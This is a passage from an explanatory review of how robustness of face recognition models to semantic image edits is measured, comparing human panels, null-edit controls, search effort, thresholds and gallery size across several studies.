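Pérez and colleagues used their own judgement to choose budgets at which faces "arguably" kept their identity. This is quick, but another laboratory can't repeat it, and nobody knows how many of the 5,000 edited faces other people would have accepted. Stricter researchers who chose budgets a quarter as large would have reported 98.3% for ArcFace instead of 84.9%.

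The gender direction shows how debatable such judgements are. Pérez and colleagues gave it the smallest of their five budgets but did not exclude it, so they evidently thought that a slightly more masculine or feminine version of a face is still the same person. But such an edit presumably changes the jaw and brows, which also help to tell people apart. Kang and colleagues left gender out of OODFace. Including it probably had little effect on ArcFace's score, since the harmful edits used less of the gender budget than of any other.

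Eyeglasses raise the opposite problem. Putting on glasses doesn't change who someone is, but Pérez and colleagues point out that people, too, have difficulty recognising someone who has put on or taken off glasses. A face can therefore still belong to the same person when a viewer can no longer tell, so a tester has to choose whether to require that the person is the same or that a viewer can still recognise them.

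### A second model as judge

A tester could automate the decision by keeping an edited face only if a second recognition model still matches it to the original. This takes little effort and is repeatable, but it is circular because the second model may have the same weakness as the first. The tester would then discard the images that would have revealed that weakness.

In BoundStyle's results, ArcFace rejected 55% of the LFW pairs at the largest budget. Edits made for one model worked on the others at about 0.76 times the original rate, so a typical second model would reject about 42% of the same images. If ArcFace had also rejected all of these, removing them would leave 58 of every 100 pairs. ArcFace accepts 45 of those, so its score would rise from 45% to 77%. The scores can't show whether the removed faces had really become other people's or whether removing them hid a weakness the two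 models share.

A judge with different weaknesses would help, but the result would then depend on which judge the tester picks. *The influence of face recognition ability and race* (Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues, 2026) compared six commercial and open-source systems with human judgements of facial similarity. Some systems agreed with people more closely than others did, according to CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026). Agreement also sometimes differed between Black and white faces, and the difference varied from system to system.

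### Identity known from capture

With real photographs, the record of who was photographed settles whether two images show the same person, even though their appearance often suggests otherwise. *Facial feature prioritization by forensic specialists* (Hahn, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes a NIST experiment that used the 40 hardest items from a test in which each item shows two photographs of one person and one of somebody else. In these items, the two different people often looked more alike than the two photographs of the same person did.

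An edited face has no record of whose face it is, because it was never photographed. The nearest substitute is a simulator, such as the one Ruiz and colleagues used, in which the original and edited images share the same settings for shape and texture. StyleGAN has no separate setting for identity, so only people can judge whether the person in the original image could plausibly look like the edited one.

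### What 181 participants made of the edits

Shapira and colleagues asked 181 participants whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Each participant saw 30 pairs, drawn at random from LFW and VGG-Face combined. Twenty of the pairs showed the same person, with one photograph unedited and the other either unedited or altered by BoundStyle or DiffPrivate. The remaining 10 pairs showed different people.

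To compare the participants with ArcFace, one has to combine its separate scores on the two datasets, weighted by the number of pairs in each. At β = 1 it accepted 94.4% of 216 LFW pairs and 80.8% of 156 VGG-Face pairs:

(0.944 × 216 + 0.808 × 156) / 372 = (204 + 126) / 372 = 88.7%

The same calculation for the other budgets gives the last column:

| BoundStyle budget β | Participants correct (95% interval) | ArcFace correct, 372 pairs |
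|---|---|---|
| No edit | About 85% | 99.2% |
| 1 | 64.8% (59.5–70.1) | 88.7% |
| 1.5 | 57.3% (51.5–63.1) | 79.6% |
| 2 | 48.2% (41.8–54.6) | 65.1% |
| 3 | 33.2% (27.5–39.3) | 40.6% |

ArcFace did better than the participants at every budget, by 24 points at β = 1 and by 7 at β = 3. Chance could explain the gap at β = 3, but not the others.

These figures can be read in two extreme ways. The first is that the edits lowered participants' scores only by changing who was in the picture. If participants accept 85% of pairs that do show the same person, then at most 76% of the edited pairs still showed the same person at β = 1 (64.8 divided by 85), and at most 39% at β = 3. ArcFace's 40.6% at β = 3 would then be about right, and its 88.7% at β = 1 would be too high. The second is that every edited pair still showed the same person and participants merely found the task harder, so all of ArcFace's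 rejections were errors. The truth is probably somewhere in between, and we can't tell where from this study. But the participants' scores make it hard to treat the whole drop from 99.2% to 40.6% as a weakness of the model.

DiffPrivate gives a different picture:

| DiffPrivate limit | Participants correct (95% interval) | ArcFace correct, 372 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69.8% (64.2–75.5) | 81.9% |
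| 3 | 67.2% (60.9–73.1) | 71.9% |
| 4 | 54.9% (49.0–60.8) | 51.7% |
| 5 | 54.5% (48.7–60.2) | 30.7% |
| 6 | 47.0% (41.1–53.0) | 24.2% |

At the two largest limits, participants beat ArcFace by more than 20 points. Lost identity can't explain that gap, because people still made these matches and the model did not. But these edits came from DiffPrivate, the search that seems to add faint pixel noise, so participants clearly beat ArcFace only where part of the damage probably wasn't semantic.

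### How far the comparison can be trusted

The participants were people the researchers could easily recruit, and they presumably didn't know most of the faces. They judged random draws from the pool, whereas ArcFace's score covers all 372 pairs, and the edits they saw may not have been the ones the search made for ArcFace. The mix of datasets matters less, because if participants saw equal numbers of LFW and VGG-Face pairs, the matching ArcFace figures would be less than two points lower for BoundStyle and less than four points lower for DiffPrivate.

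A more serious difference is how ArcFace and the participants reached their decisions. Shapira and colleagues set ArcFace's threshold in advance so that it would accept 1% of strangers, whereas each participant chose how much resemblance to require. Someone who answers "different" whenever in doubt will do badly on same-person pairs without being bad at recognising faces, and visible editing might make people more doubtful. Hahn and colleagues avoided this format because face specialists tend to answer cautiously, which can hide how accurate they are.

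Shapira and colleagues reply that the highest budgets are stress tests. That is a fair answer for β = 3, but it doesn't apply to β = 1, their smallest budget, where participants were already 20 points less accurate than on unedited pairs. They also say they avoided budgets above 3 to help preserve identity, yet at 3 the participants rejected two thirds of the same-person pairs.

The study produced one percentage per budget, which can show that a budget is too large but not which images a tester should discard.

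### Nine judges for every pair

In *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023) tested whether recognition models are less accurate for some races and genders. They generated 600 faces with EG3D, a face generator with explicit control over pose, and varied the pose, lighting, age and expression of each face separately. This gave them 12,000 pairs intended to show the same person and 36,000 intended to show different people. They collected judgements on every pair.

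Nine annotators rated each pair on a five-point scale from "likely same" to "likely different". In total, 1,905 people made 432,000 judgements. Liang and colleagues dropped the two highest and two lowest ratings for each pair and averaged the remaining five. They labelled a pair as the same person if the average was 0.3 or less, where 0 means "likely same" and 1 means "likely different".

Suppose four annotators answer "likely same" (0), three "possibly same" (0.25), one "not sure" (0.5) and one "likely different" (1). Dropping the two lowest and two highest scores leaves 0, 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25, which average 0.15. The pair therefore counts as the same person, even though one annotator answered "likely different".

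The annotators mostly agreed with the intended identities, but disagreed with them on a "significant number" of images. Liang and colleagues say the cause may be errors in the image generation or natural differences in how people see faces. In either case, the label is based on the annotators' judgment. If they think an older version of a face is somebody else, the pair is labeled as two different people, and a model that rejects the match is correct. This removes the problem in BoundStyle's score, which counts every rejection as a failure.

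The labels near the cutoff are uncertain. A pair whose middle five answers are 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.5 averages 0.35, so it counts as different people at a cutoff of 0.3 and as the same person at 0.4. Liang and colleagues tried cutoffs of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and saw much the same trends. They also report that the nine answers typically had a standard deviation of about 0.3, which they call good consistency. But the largest possible standard deviation on this scale is about 0.5, when the annotators split evenly between the two ends, and 0.3 is larger than the gap between neighbouring answers. Nine different annotators might well give many borderline pairs the other label.

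With these labels, the three models performed worse when pose or expression changed than when age or lighting did. Their errors were lowest on white faces. The edits were mild by the standards of a worst-case search. They changed one attribute at a time, turned the head by no more than 30 degrees, and did not target any model's weaknesses.

Annotators may also have relied on clues that have little to do with the face. Two images that start from the same code often have nearly identical hair, which makes them easy to match. Liang and colleagues found similar trends when they removed the hair. They could not ensure that their annotators came from different parts of the world. This matters because people are better at telling apart faces from their own demographic group. They also did not show the annotators any photographs of real people, so we don't know how often this panel would misjudge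 pairs whose true identity is recorded.

### How well people match unfamiliar faces

That last gap matters because ordinary people are not very good at this task. Participants in Shapira and colleagues' study got about 15% of the unedited pairs wrong, while ArcFace got under 1% wrong.

Individuals also differ a great deal in how they judge faces. Dobolyi and colleagues gave nearly 4,000 people a standard test of face recognition ability. Those with high scores were much more likely to see similarities between faces the way the algorithms did, CU Boulder Today reports. Dobolyi cautioned that an average person may do no better than a given algorithm. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?*, accuracy also depended on the race of the viewer and of the person in the picture. A panel's verdict on an edited face therefore depends partly on who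 is on the panel.

In a release from the Australian university UNSW (2025), a researcher said that humans can still have an advantage over algorithms in poor conditions, especially with people they know well. DiffPrivate is supposed to leave a face recognisable to the person's friends, so they are the natural judges of its edits. A border officer has never met the traveller and so lacks that familiarity.

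Trained specialists do better than the public. *Perceptual expertise in forensic facial image comparison* (Phillips, White and colleagues, 2015) compared untrained students with forensic examiners, who testify in court on whether two images show the same person. Averaging all the examiners' scores gave a near-perfect 0.997, according to NIST. *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* (Hahn, Tang and colleagues) reports that both examiners and super-recognisers, people with an unusual natural talent for faces, outperform the general population. *A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage for Masked Face* (Noyes, 2025) found the advantage for masked faces too, so it extends to at least one large change in appearance.

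In a 2026 experiment, Hahn and colleagues studied which parts of a face specialists use. They showed 27 specialists portraits of two different people and a hidden third photograph of one of them. The specialists uncovered the hidden face one feature at a time until they were ready to say whose it was. They lost no points for the first feature and 30 for each one after that. A correct answer earned 100 points, and a wrong one lost 200. The specialists often chose correctly after seeing only one or two features, and they strongly preferred to uncover ears. Their choice of feature also depended on how similar the two visible faces were.

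Ears were also the most common answer in an earlier survey. *The performance of practitioners conducting facial comparisons on images of children* reports that 63 of 120 practitioners mentioned ears when asked about their strategies, while 21 mentioned gut feeling. If an edit that makes a face older also reshapes the ears, an untrained panel might miss the change to the ears, but a specialist probably would not.

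Specialists are scarce, though. Hahn and colleagues needed almost nine months to recruit 27 of them, so specialists could check a sample of edited faces but not label tens of thousands. Pooling ordinary people's answers is more practical. The University of Adelaide's *Checking it twice* reports that combining two people's decisions raised accuracy by around 8.5%, and combining three people's raised it by up to 12%.

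The panel could also include an algorithm. NIST reports that one examiner working with one top algorithm was more accurate than two examiners together. Such a pairing makes sense in a police investigation, but it would make a robustness test circular again, because the algorithm might share the weaknesses of the model under test.

The instructions also affect the result. In *Feature instructions improve face-matching accuracy*, people rated the similarity of eleven facial features before deciding whether two faces matched, which made them more accurate on same-person pairs but not on different-person pairs. A panel that works this way might accept more edited faces than one that answers on first impression, so two laboratories could set different limits on how much a face may be edited just because they worded the task differently.

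### A study that would settle it

Existing studies have not asked a panel to judge edited and real changes side by side, under the same rules as the model. To do this, researchers could photograph a few hundred volunteers with and without glasses, smiling and serious, facing the camera and turned away, and collect a portrait of each from ten years earlier. They would then use an editing tool to make the same changes, with several limits on the size of the edit, and apply the same edits to an equal number of photo pairs that show two different people.

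At least nine people would rate every pair, and their average rating would be the panel's match score. The researchers could then set the panel's threshold as they would the model's, so that it accepts 1% of unedited stranger pairs. Forensic examiners and friends of the volunteers could each judge a sample of the pairs as a check on the main panel.

For 1,000 edited pairs that started out as the same person, the result might look like this (the numbers are invented):

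| | Panel accepts | Panel rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Model accepts | 510 | 140 |
| Model rejects | 90 | 260 |

The usual robust accuracy would be 65%, because the model accepts 650 of the 1,000 pairs. On the 600 pairs that the panel accepts, it would be 85%. The 90 pairs that the panel accepts but the model rejects are the best candidates for real errors.

The pairs that the panel rejects are harder to interpret, since the panel may have failed to recognise someone. The real photographs would help because the identities of the people in them are on record. Suppose the panel rejects 40% of the faces that the tool has aged by about ten years. If it rejects only 5% of the real pairs showing the same person ten years apart, the tool is changing faces more than ten years of ageing would, and the budget is too large. If it also rejects 40% of the real pairs, its rejections are not evidence that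 the edits changed anyone's identity.

The number of judgements needed would be manageable. A worst-case search makes different edits for every model, so each model needs its own judgements. Shapira and colleagues used seven models, 372 pairs and four BoundStyle budgets. Nine judgements for each combination would come to about 94,000, less than a quarter of the number Liang and colleagues collected.

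## Does the failure come from the attribute or from the editing tool?

Suppose a model matches two photographs of Anna, then rejects the pair after a tool has made her look 20 years older in one of them. Everyone who sees the edited picture agrees that it still shows Anna. The model has made a mistake, but ageing may not be the cause. The tool had to rebuild her face before ageing it, and may have made her eyes slightly too narrow. It may also have added glasses along with the wrinkles, or left a faint, invisible pattern in the pixels. A developer who concludes that the model handles ageing badly might spend months collecting photographs of older people without fixing the problem.

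### What else can break the match

Reconstruction error comes from inversion, the search for a code l whose image G(l) reproduces the photograph x. The match is rarely exact, so the total change to an edited picture has two parts:

G(l + δ) − x = [G(l + δ) − G(l)] + [G(l) − x]

The first bracket is the edit, and the second is the reconstruction error, which remains even when δ is zero. Pérez and colleagues avoid this error because their reference images come from the same generator as the edited ones, but anyone who starts from real photographs has to account for it.

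Shapira and colleagues tried to keep reconstruction error small in BoundStyle, but they don't seem to report how often the models accept an unedited reconstruction. Their results for DiffPrivate suggest that this error could matter. At the smallest distance limit, the seven models still accepted 99% of the LFW pairs on average, but only 74% of the VGG-Face pairs, down from 99% before any edit. Doubling the limit lowered acceptance of the VGG-Face pairs by just eight more points. Poor reconstruction of the VGG-Face pictures would produce a large drop at the first step, but the drop could also mean that those pairs were closer to the threshold to begin with. Measuring acceptance at a limit of zero would show which explanation is right.

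Entanglement means that attributes change together in latent space. InterFaceGAN finds its age direction by separating the codes of older faces from those of younger ones. If the older faces wear glasses more often, the direction will partly point towards glasses. Suppose the age and glasses directions each have length 1 and overlap by 0.3 (their dot product). An edit that moves the code 0.5 along the age direction then also moves it 0.15 towards glasses, although the tester's record says that the glasses setting was zero. One can subtract the overlap:

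v′ = v_age − (v_age · v_glasses) v_glasses

This removes the overlap between the two directions, but the generator may still draw glasses on some of the older faces, because its output doesn't change linearly with the code.

Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that their directions remain somewhat entangled. The age direction was particularly unstable, and the same step along it changed few features in an adult's face but several in a child's. Many of the failed examples they considered unconvincing involved children. Extreme poses produced visible defects, which they blame for some of the apparent sensitivity to pose. BoundStyle has a similar problem. Its main direction makes people look older, thins their hair and grows their beards, so a failure along it can't be attributed to age alone.

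The remaining cause is hidden pixel noise. A gradient search favors any change that lowers the match score. If the image generator can produce faint patterns that cause errors in the recognition model, the search may find them, and researchers will wrongly attribute the failure to the visible edit.

### Evidence of noise in DiffPrivate

A filter that removes fine detail but keeps the visible edit can test for hidden noise. JPEG compression, for example, leaves an artificially aged face looking old. If the model recognises the person after compression, fine detail must have contributed to the failure.

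Shapira and colleagues tried this with several filters on images that DiffPrivate had edited to fool undefended models. With ResNet, the filters restored up to 31.5 percentage points of accuracy. With RepVGG at the largest limit, a filter that reduces the number of distinct colours raised acceptance of the LFW pairs from 38.0% to 69.9%. DiffPure, which adds noise to a picture and then removes it with a diffusion model, restored up to 36.6 points. That figure is harder to interpret because the diffusion model may also undo some of the visible edit when it redraws parts of the face.

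They also compared the edited images with the originals in the frequency domain, which separates coarse changes, such as shading across a cheek, from fine ones, such as speckle. Finer patterns lie at a greater distance r from the centre of the frequency plot. Over 90% of the energy of BoundStyle's changes lay within r ≈ 15, while the same share for DiffPrivate extended to r ≈ 30.

So DiffPrivate at least partly measures sensitivity to noise. We can't tell from the filters how large that part is, since they may leave some of the noise and also remove detail the model relies on.

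### The four checks on BoundStyle

BoundStyle can't add arbitrary noise, because every image it makes comes out of StyleGAN3. But a generator may still be able to produce harmful fine patterns, so Shapira and colleagues offer four pieces of evidence that the visible changes cause the failures:

- The changes are concentrated in low frequencies, as described above.
- Noise-removing filters restore at most six points of accuracy.
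- Adding pixel noise to the StyleAT training changes robustness to BoundStyle by only about one point in either direction, but improves robustness to DiffPrivate by up to 9.3 points.
- The main directions of the edits correspond to changes such as ageing, pose and lighting.

The frequency result is only weak evidence against hidden noise. Suppose a visible edit changes each pixel by 30 brightness levels, and hidden noise changes it by another 4. Energy grows with the square of the change, so the noise makes up 16/916 of the total, or less than 2%. That would fit easily into the 10% of energy that the 90% figure leaves out. The filter and training results are more convincing because they measure the effect on recognition. Together, they make hidden noise an unlikely explanation for most of BoundStyle's success.

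None of the four checks addresses reconstruction error, which is also mostly coarse and would remain after filtering. The fourth check is partly evidence against the claim, because the directions mix attributes. DiffPure also lowered accuracy on BoundStyle's images by up to six points, perhaps because the redrawing itself makes a face harder to recognize.

### Eight edits with nearly the same score

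OODFace, the fixed test set with five levels per edit, offers a chance to look for a tool's cost, because its edits come from different tools. AdaFace scores 99.83% on the unedited LFW pairs, and as follows on the edited ones:

| Edit | Tool | Level 1 | Level 5 | Average of five levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | PTI | 96.82% | 95.74% | 96.48% |
| Older | PTI | 96.81% | 96.24% | 96.60% |
| Mouth closed | PTI | 96.86% | 96.49% | 96.69% |
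| Mouth open | PTI | 96.82% | 96.44% | 96.65% |
| Eyes closed | GANSpace | 96.79% | 96.34% | 96.61% |
| Eyes open | GANSpace | 96.82% | 96.59% | 96.71% |
| Head turned left | PTI | 96.82% | 96.74% | 96.79% |
| Head turned right | PTI | 96.82% | 96.69% | 96.77% |
| Bangs and glasses | HiSD | 99.78% | 98.44% | 99.31% |
| Makeup | BeautyGAN | 99.67% | 99.78% | 99.70% |

At level 1, the first eight edits each lower AdaFace's score by about three points, and the resulting scores differ by less than a tenth of a point. Slightly opening the mouth, turning the head and ageing the skin are unlikely to affect recognition equally. PTI and GANSpace both work through a generator, so the eight edits presumably share a reconstruction step, which could explain the similar drops. HiSD and BeautyGAN alter the photograph more directly, and their mildest edits barely lower the score.

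Averaged over the eight edits at level 1, all 19 models lose almost the same amount, between 3.0 and 3.2 points. This includes SphereFace, the weakest on unedited pairs, and AdaFace, the strongest. Weak models normally lose more than strong ones on harder photographs, and they do here as the edits get stronger. Between levels 1 and 5 of the "younger" edit, SphereFace loses another 2.6 points and AdaFace only 1.1.

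The editing tool may not be turning heads very far. Kang and colleagues describe level 1 as a slight turn and level 5 as a full side view, yet AdaFace's score drops by only about a tenth of a point between them. On unedited images from CFP-FP, where the profile pictures are real photographs, AdaFace scores 95.45%, more than four points below its LFW score.

The editing tool would produce this pattern if it lowered scores by a fixed amount whichever attribute it edited. This is an inference from the scores that Kang and colleagues don't draw. They attribute the larger losses from ageing to wrinkles and loose skin. Their CFP-V results partly support the inference, since at level 1 the eight edits again lower any one model's score by similar amounts. But on CFP-V the drop varies between models, from about 0.9 points for SphereFace to 3.9 for MobileNet, so it can't come only from a fixed set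 of ruined images that every model gets wrong.

The paper's appendices don't show whether the attribute or the editing tool causes the failure. The implementation appendix lists the tools and describes the levels, and the realism appendix compares edited faces with real photographs from AgeDB. Neither includes a score for pictures that went through a tool without an edit.

### The null edit

A null edit is an image that has gone through the whole editing process with no attribute changed. The tool finds a code, leaves it alone, generates the face, and crops and saves it as usual. In the notation above, it is G(l). Scoring the null edits splits the loss in two:

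cost of the tool = accuracy on unedited images − accuracy on null edits

cost of the attribute = accuracy on null edits − accuracy on edited images

Suppose one tool makes faces older, another adds glasses, and a model scores 99.5% on the unedited photographs (all numbers are invented):

| | Ageing tool | Glasses tool |
|---|---|---|
| Null edit | 96.5% | 99.4% |
| Edited | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| Loss compared with unedited images | 3.5 points | 1.5 points |
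| Loss compared with null edits | 0.5 points | 1.4 points |

With the control, glasses are almost three times as harmful as ageing, so the developer should collect photographs of people with and without glasses. Omitting the control makes ageing seem more than twice as harmful as glasses.

The subtraction may underestimate the attribute's effect, because a pair that already fails after the null edit can't fail again when the face is made older. A null edit may also push a pair that still matches so close to the threshold that an otherwise harmless amount of ageing makes it fail. Reporting match scores as well as accuracy would reveal both problems.

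A null edit also does not detect entanglement or hidden noise, because both appear only when the code moves. To check for them, a tester could add a control that moves the code the same distance in a random direction, and run the edited images through a filter.

### Are glasses worse than ageing?

Two studies rank the attributes in nearly opposite ways. In the worst-case search by Pérez and colleagues, eyeglasses are the most damaging attribute for all three models. In OODFace, by Kang and colleagues, accessories are the least damaging group and age is the most damaging.

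Pérez and colleagues obtained their ranking from the harmful edits themselves, by working out how much of each edit's size went to each attribute after dividing by its budget. They then ran the search again with only one attribute available at a time, which gave these robust accuracies:

| Model | Eyeglasses | Age | Pose | Smile | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 95.6% | 98.9% | 99.4% | 99.9% | 100% |
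| FaceNet, CASIA-WebFace | 88.7% | 95.9% | 99.1% | 99.2% | 99.3% |
| FaceNet, VGGFace2 | 86.2% | 93.8% | 98.4% | 98.6% | 98.7% |

The ranking of attributes depends on their budgets. Gender has the smallest budget and does the least damage here. The ranking also depends on the search method. FAB, which has no fixed limit, relied most on gender for ArcFace and one of the FaceNets. Pérez and colleagues point out that FAB's edits need not preserve identity, so gender may rank high simply because changing it turns the face into somebody else's.

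The OODFace ranking is more doubtful because it compares edits from different tools without a null edit. It also averages the results for bangs and glasses with those for makeup, an edit that does little harm. Even without any correction, bangs and glasses are the most damaging of the ten edits for FaceNet and SphereFace.

Level 1 can serve as a rough substitute for the missing control. It contains a mild edit, so measuring the further loss from level 1 to level 5 understates the effect of the attribute, but it removes most of any fixed cost:

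| Model | Younger | Older | Bangs and glasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaFace | 1.1 points | 0.6 points | 1.3 points |
| ArcFace | 1.3 points | 1.0 points | 2.6 points |
| FaceNet | 2.7 points | 1.8 points | 7.4 points |

Bangs and glasses now cause the largest losses for all three models, which brings OODFace's ranking much closer to the other one. The agreement is only partial, because level 5 isn't equally severe across the edits, and the bangs that come with the glasses may cause much of the loss. Still, OODFace gives little reason to think ageing is the greater weakness. NIST's results on real photographs don't suggest it either, at least for adults, because the best algorithms did about as well on mugshots taken 12 or more years apart as on mugshots in general.

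### Digital masks and real ones

Face masks allow a comparison between an edited attribute and a real one, because researchers tested both in 2020. NIST used software to draw masks onto existing photographs. The best algorithms failed to match about 0.3% of unmasked pairs and about 5% of pairs in which one photograph had a digital mask. Many otherwise competent algorithms failed on 20 to 50% of the masked pairs. The US Department of Homeland Security asked volunteers to walk up to cameras with and without their own masks. The median system identified about 93% of them without masks and 77% with masks, while the best system's rate fell from about 100% to 96%.

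Both tests found a loss of four or five points for the best systems and a much larger one for many others. The agreement is encouraging, but the people, cameras, algorithms and tasks all differed, so it may be partly coincidence. A proper comparison would require photographing the same volunteers with and without real masks, drawing digital masks on the bare faces, and running one algorithm on all the images.

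Drawing a mask on a face also carries an unusually low risk of unintended changes to the image. The software covers the lower half of the face and leaves the other pixels unchanged, so there is no reconstruction error and the null edit is the original photograph. Success with digital masks is therefore weak evidence that a generator can age a face realistically.

### Do synthetic results predict real ones?

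Colbois, de Freitas Pereira and Marcel (2021) tested this more broadly in *On the use of automatically generated synthetic image datasets for benchmarking face recognition*. They used StyleGAN2 to generate faces of people who don't exist, then varied each face's lighting, pose and expression to imitate Multi-PIE, a set of studio photographs of real people that vary in the same ways. The recognition systems often had similar error rates and rankings on the synthetic and real sets.

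That supports using synthetic faces to compare systems. It is weaker evidence about what causes the failures, because a tool that makes every pair slightly harder can lower every system's score without changing their order. The same objection applies to the AgeDB comparison in OODFace, where four models kept the same order on edited and real faces.

On the real photographs in AgeDB, all four models score 1.5 to 2 points lower on young faces than on old ones. The edits don't reproduce this gap, as scores on the younger and older versions of the edited faces differ by at most 0.3 points. The test on real photographs may have been too small for this to be strong evidence against the tool, but a validation study should check for such differences because they concern the attribute itself.

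Ruiz and colleagues came closer to such a check when they used their simulator to expose the weakness of a network trained without faces turned to one side. One could test an ageing tool the same way by training a network without photographs of older people. If the tool works, this network should lose more accuracy than a normally trained one on faces edited to look older, but about as much on null edits.

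## Which number should be reported?

Two laboratories can publish very different scores for the same model on the same kind of edits because they search, count and set thresholds differently. This can happen even when a panel has confirmed that every edited face still shows the same person and null edits have ruled out damage from the editing tool.

### Worst case or average

If two models are tested on ten faces with ten edits each, model A might fail on one edit of every face and model B on all ten edits of a single face. Both would be right on 90% of the images. A worst-case test counts a face as correct only if the model is right on every edit, so model A would score 0% and model B would score 90%.

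Most travellers at a border gate are not trying to fool it, so its operator needs an average error rate, with each change in appearance weighted by how often it occurs. As an invented example, suppose the gate wrongly rejects 1% of travellers who look much as they do in their passports, 3% of those with new glasses and 20% of those who turn their heads. If these groups make up 80%, 15% and 5% of travellers, the gate wrongly rejects 2.25% of travellers overall. A plain average of the three rates would be 8%. OODFace takes a plain average over its ten edits, so closed eyes count as much as ageing.

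A bank that opens accounts online needs a worst-case figure, because a fraudster can edit a picture, submit it, and try another edit if the first one fails. But BoundStyle's robust accuracy is the wrong worst-case figure for the bank. Shapira and colleagues mention online identity checks as a setting where people may submit edited pictures, but their search only looks for edits that make the model miss the right person. That error matters to police looking for someone who wants to avoid recognition, whereas the bank mainly fears that a stranger will pass as a customer.

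A worst-case score also depends on what the attacker knows. With DiffPrivate at its largest limit, the SwinT model accepted 49% of the LFW pairs when the search had access to SwinT itself. When the search used one of the convolutional networks instead, SwinT accepted 90 to 97% of the edited pairs. A bank that keeps its model secret could reasonably quote the higher range until the model leaks or someone finds edits that transfer better from other models.

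A study can report more than one figure. *SCOUT* (Todorov, Rot and colleagues, 2026), which edits embeddings directly instead of images, reports the mean, 95th-percentile and worst FNMR together.

### How long the search ran

A longer search can only lower a robust accuracy. Pérez and colleagues measured by how much on ArcFace, using 16 combinations of starts and steps and always the same budget:

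| Steps from each start | 1 start | 5 starts | 10 starts | 20 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2% | 96.8% | 95.0% | 93.2% |
| 5 | 95.0% | 87.8% | 85.8% | 84.3% |
| 10 | 94.1% | 86.1% | 84.5% | 83.4% |
| 20 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 83.8% | 83.0% |

The score falls by 16 points from the top left corner to the bottom right, twice the eight-point gap between ArcFace and the better FaceNet model in the main experiment.

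Reporting the total number of steps is not enough to make two results comparable. One run of 20 steps leaves ArcFace at 93.5%, while five runs of five steps, 25 in total, bring it down to 87.8%. Results also vary under the same settings, presumably because the starting points are random: ten runs of ten steps gave 84.5% in one experiment and 84.9% in the main one.

The choice of search algorithm can matter more than the search effort. FAB found three harmful edits within the budget, while the gradient search found 753. FAB's main figure, the average size of the smallest harmful edit, ranged from 22.1 to 2.6 depending on how many starts and target identities it was given. A reader who saw only the 22.1 would think ArcFace more than eight times as robust as a reader who saw only the 2.6.

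Shapira and colleagues varied the number of steps for both of their searches against ResNet on LFW:

| BoundStyle steps (β = 3) | Pairs accepted | DiffPrivate steps (limit 5) | Pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51.2% | 10 | 98.2% |
| 10 | 47.4% | 50 | 51.9% |
| 15 | 47.2% | 70 | 41.7% |
| 30 | 39.5% | 100 | 41.2% |
| 50 | 38.8% | 250 | 41.2% |

ResNet looks almost immune after ten steps of DiffPrivate, but fails on most pairs after 70. In BoundStyle, the score barely moves between 10 and 15 steps, then drops by almost eight points by step 30, so it would be easy to mistake the early results for a plateau and stop too soon. Shapira and colleagues continued past their chosen settings, to 50 and 250 steps, and found little further change, which makes their scores more credible than those of a search that nobody has tried to extend.

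### How many people are in the gallery

In an identification test, every additional person in the gallery is another chance for a wrong match. Pérez and colleagues attacked the same 5,000 faces in galleries of different sizes. For the three models together, robust accuracy fell from around 85% with 5,000 identities to around 70% with a million. ArcFace alone still scored 84.9% with 100,000 identities.

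The drop is smaller than it would be if every stranger had the same small chance of outranking an edited face. In that case, a gallery 200 times as large would reduce 85% to practically zero (0.85 to the power of 200). So the risk must be very uneven. Almost no stranger would outrank most faces, but a minority of faces have close lookalikes or embeddings that shift a lot when someone edits the image.

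Gallery size also matters more when the photographs are hard to recognise. In *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) searched for police portraits in galleries of 2,500 to 12,500 people. With the original portraits, the system correctly judged at least 99.8% of enrolled people to be enrolled, whatever the gallery's size. When the researchers shrank the portraits to 14 by 14 pixels, the share was 71.8% in the smallest gallery and 64.1% in the largest, even though they chose a new threshold for each gallery. Low resolution is not a semantic edit, but a semantic edit that lowers match scores should have a similar effect.

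A phone maker can ignore gallery size, but robust accuracy measured on a gallery of 100,000 probably overstates what a police force with 12 million portraits would get.

### Where the threshold lies

Pérez and colleagues used no threshold, while Shapira and colleagues set one at a 1% false match rate on unedited LFW pairs. When Kang and colleagues tested commercial services, they chose the best threshold for each dataset.

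An FMR of 1% is lenient. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) set four commercial algorithms to FMRs between one in 1,000 and one in a million, and their FNMR was at or below 1% at every setting. NIST's border tests also use one in a million. An invented example shows how much this could change a robust accuracy. Suppose all scores follow normal distributions:

| Pairs | Mean score | Standard deviation | Accepted at 1% FMR (T = 0.19) | Accepted at one in a million (T = 0.38) |
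|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 0.00 | 0.08 | 1% | 0.0001% |
| Same person, unedited | 0.70 | 0.10 | Over 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Same person, edited | 0.35 | 0.12 | 91% | 40% |

The stricter threshold makes almost no difference to the unedited pairs but more than halves the score on the edited ones. ArcFace scored 94.4% after BoundStyle's search at β = 1, and nobody can tell from the published percentages what it would score at a threshold a border agency would accept.

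Choosing a new threshold for each set of images makes a system look better than it would be in use, because an operator who doesn't know in advance how poor the next picture will be can't re-tune the threshold for it. Pangelinan and colleagues set a threshold of 0.495 using good portraits. On the 14-by-14 portraits, the system then accepted only 0.6 to 1.7% of enrolled people as being in the gallery. With the threshold re-tuned to each condition, the share rose to between 63 and 72%. But the re-tuned system also wrongly accepted 28 to 38% of people who were not in the gallery, and when it accepted someone who was, it often named the wrong person.

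A threshold copied from earlier work can also be wrong. In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) examined 13 published methods for altering photographs so that software no longer recognises the person. Ten of them use the same four thresholds, which date from 2021 and supposedly give an FMR of 1%. The thresholds give roughly that rate if the software first aligns and crops the face. Many of the evaluations instead shrink the whole photograph to the size the network expects, and the same thresholds then give an FMR of 2.3 to 5.4%. Two papers tested the same method on the same dataset with the same nominal thresholds, yet their results differ by up to 23.7 points on one model.

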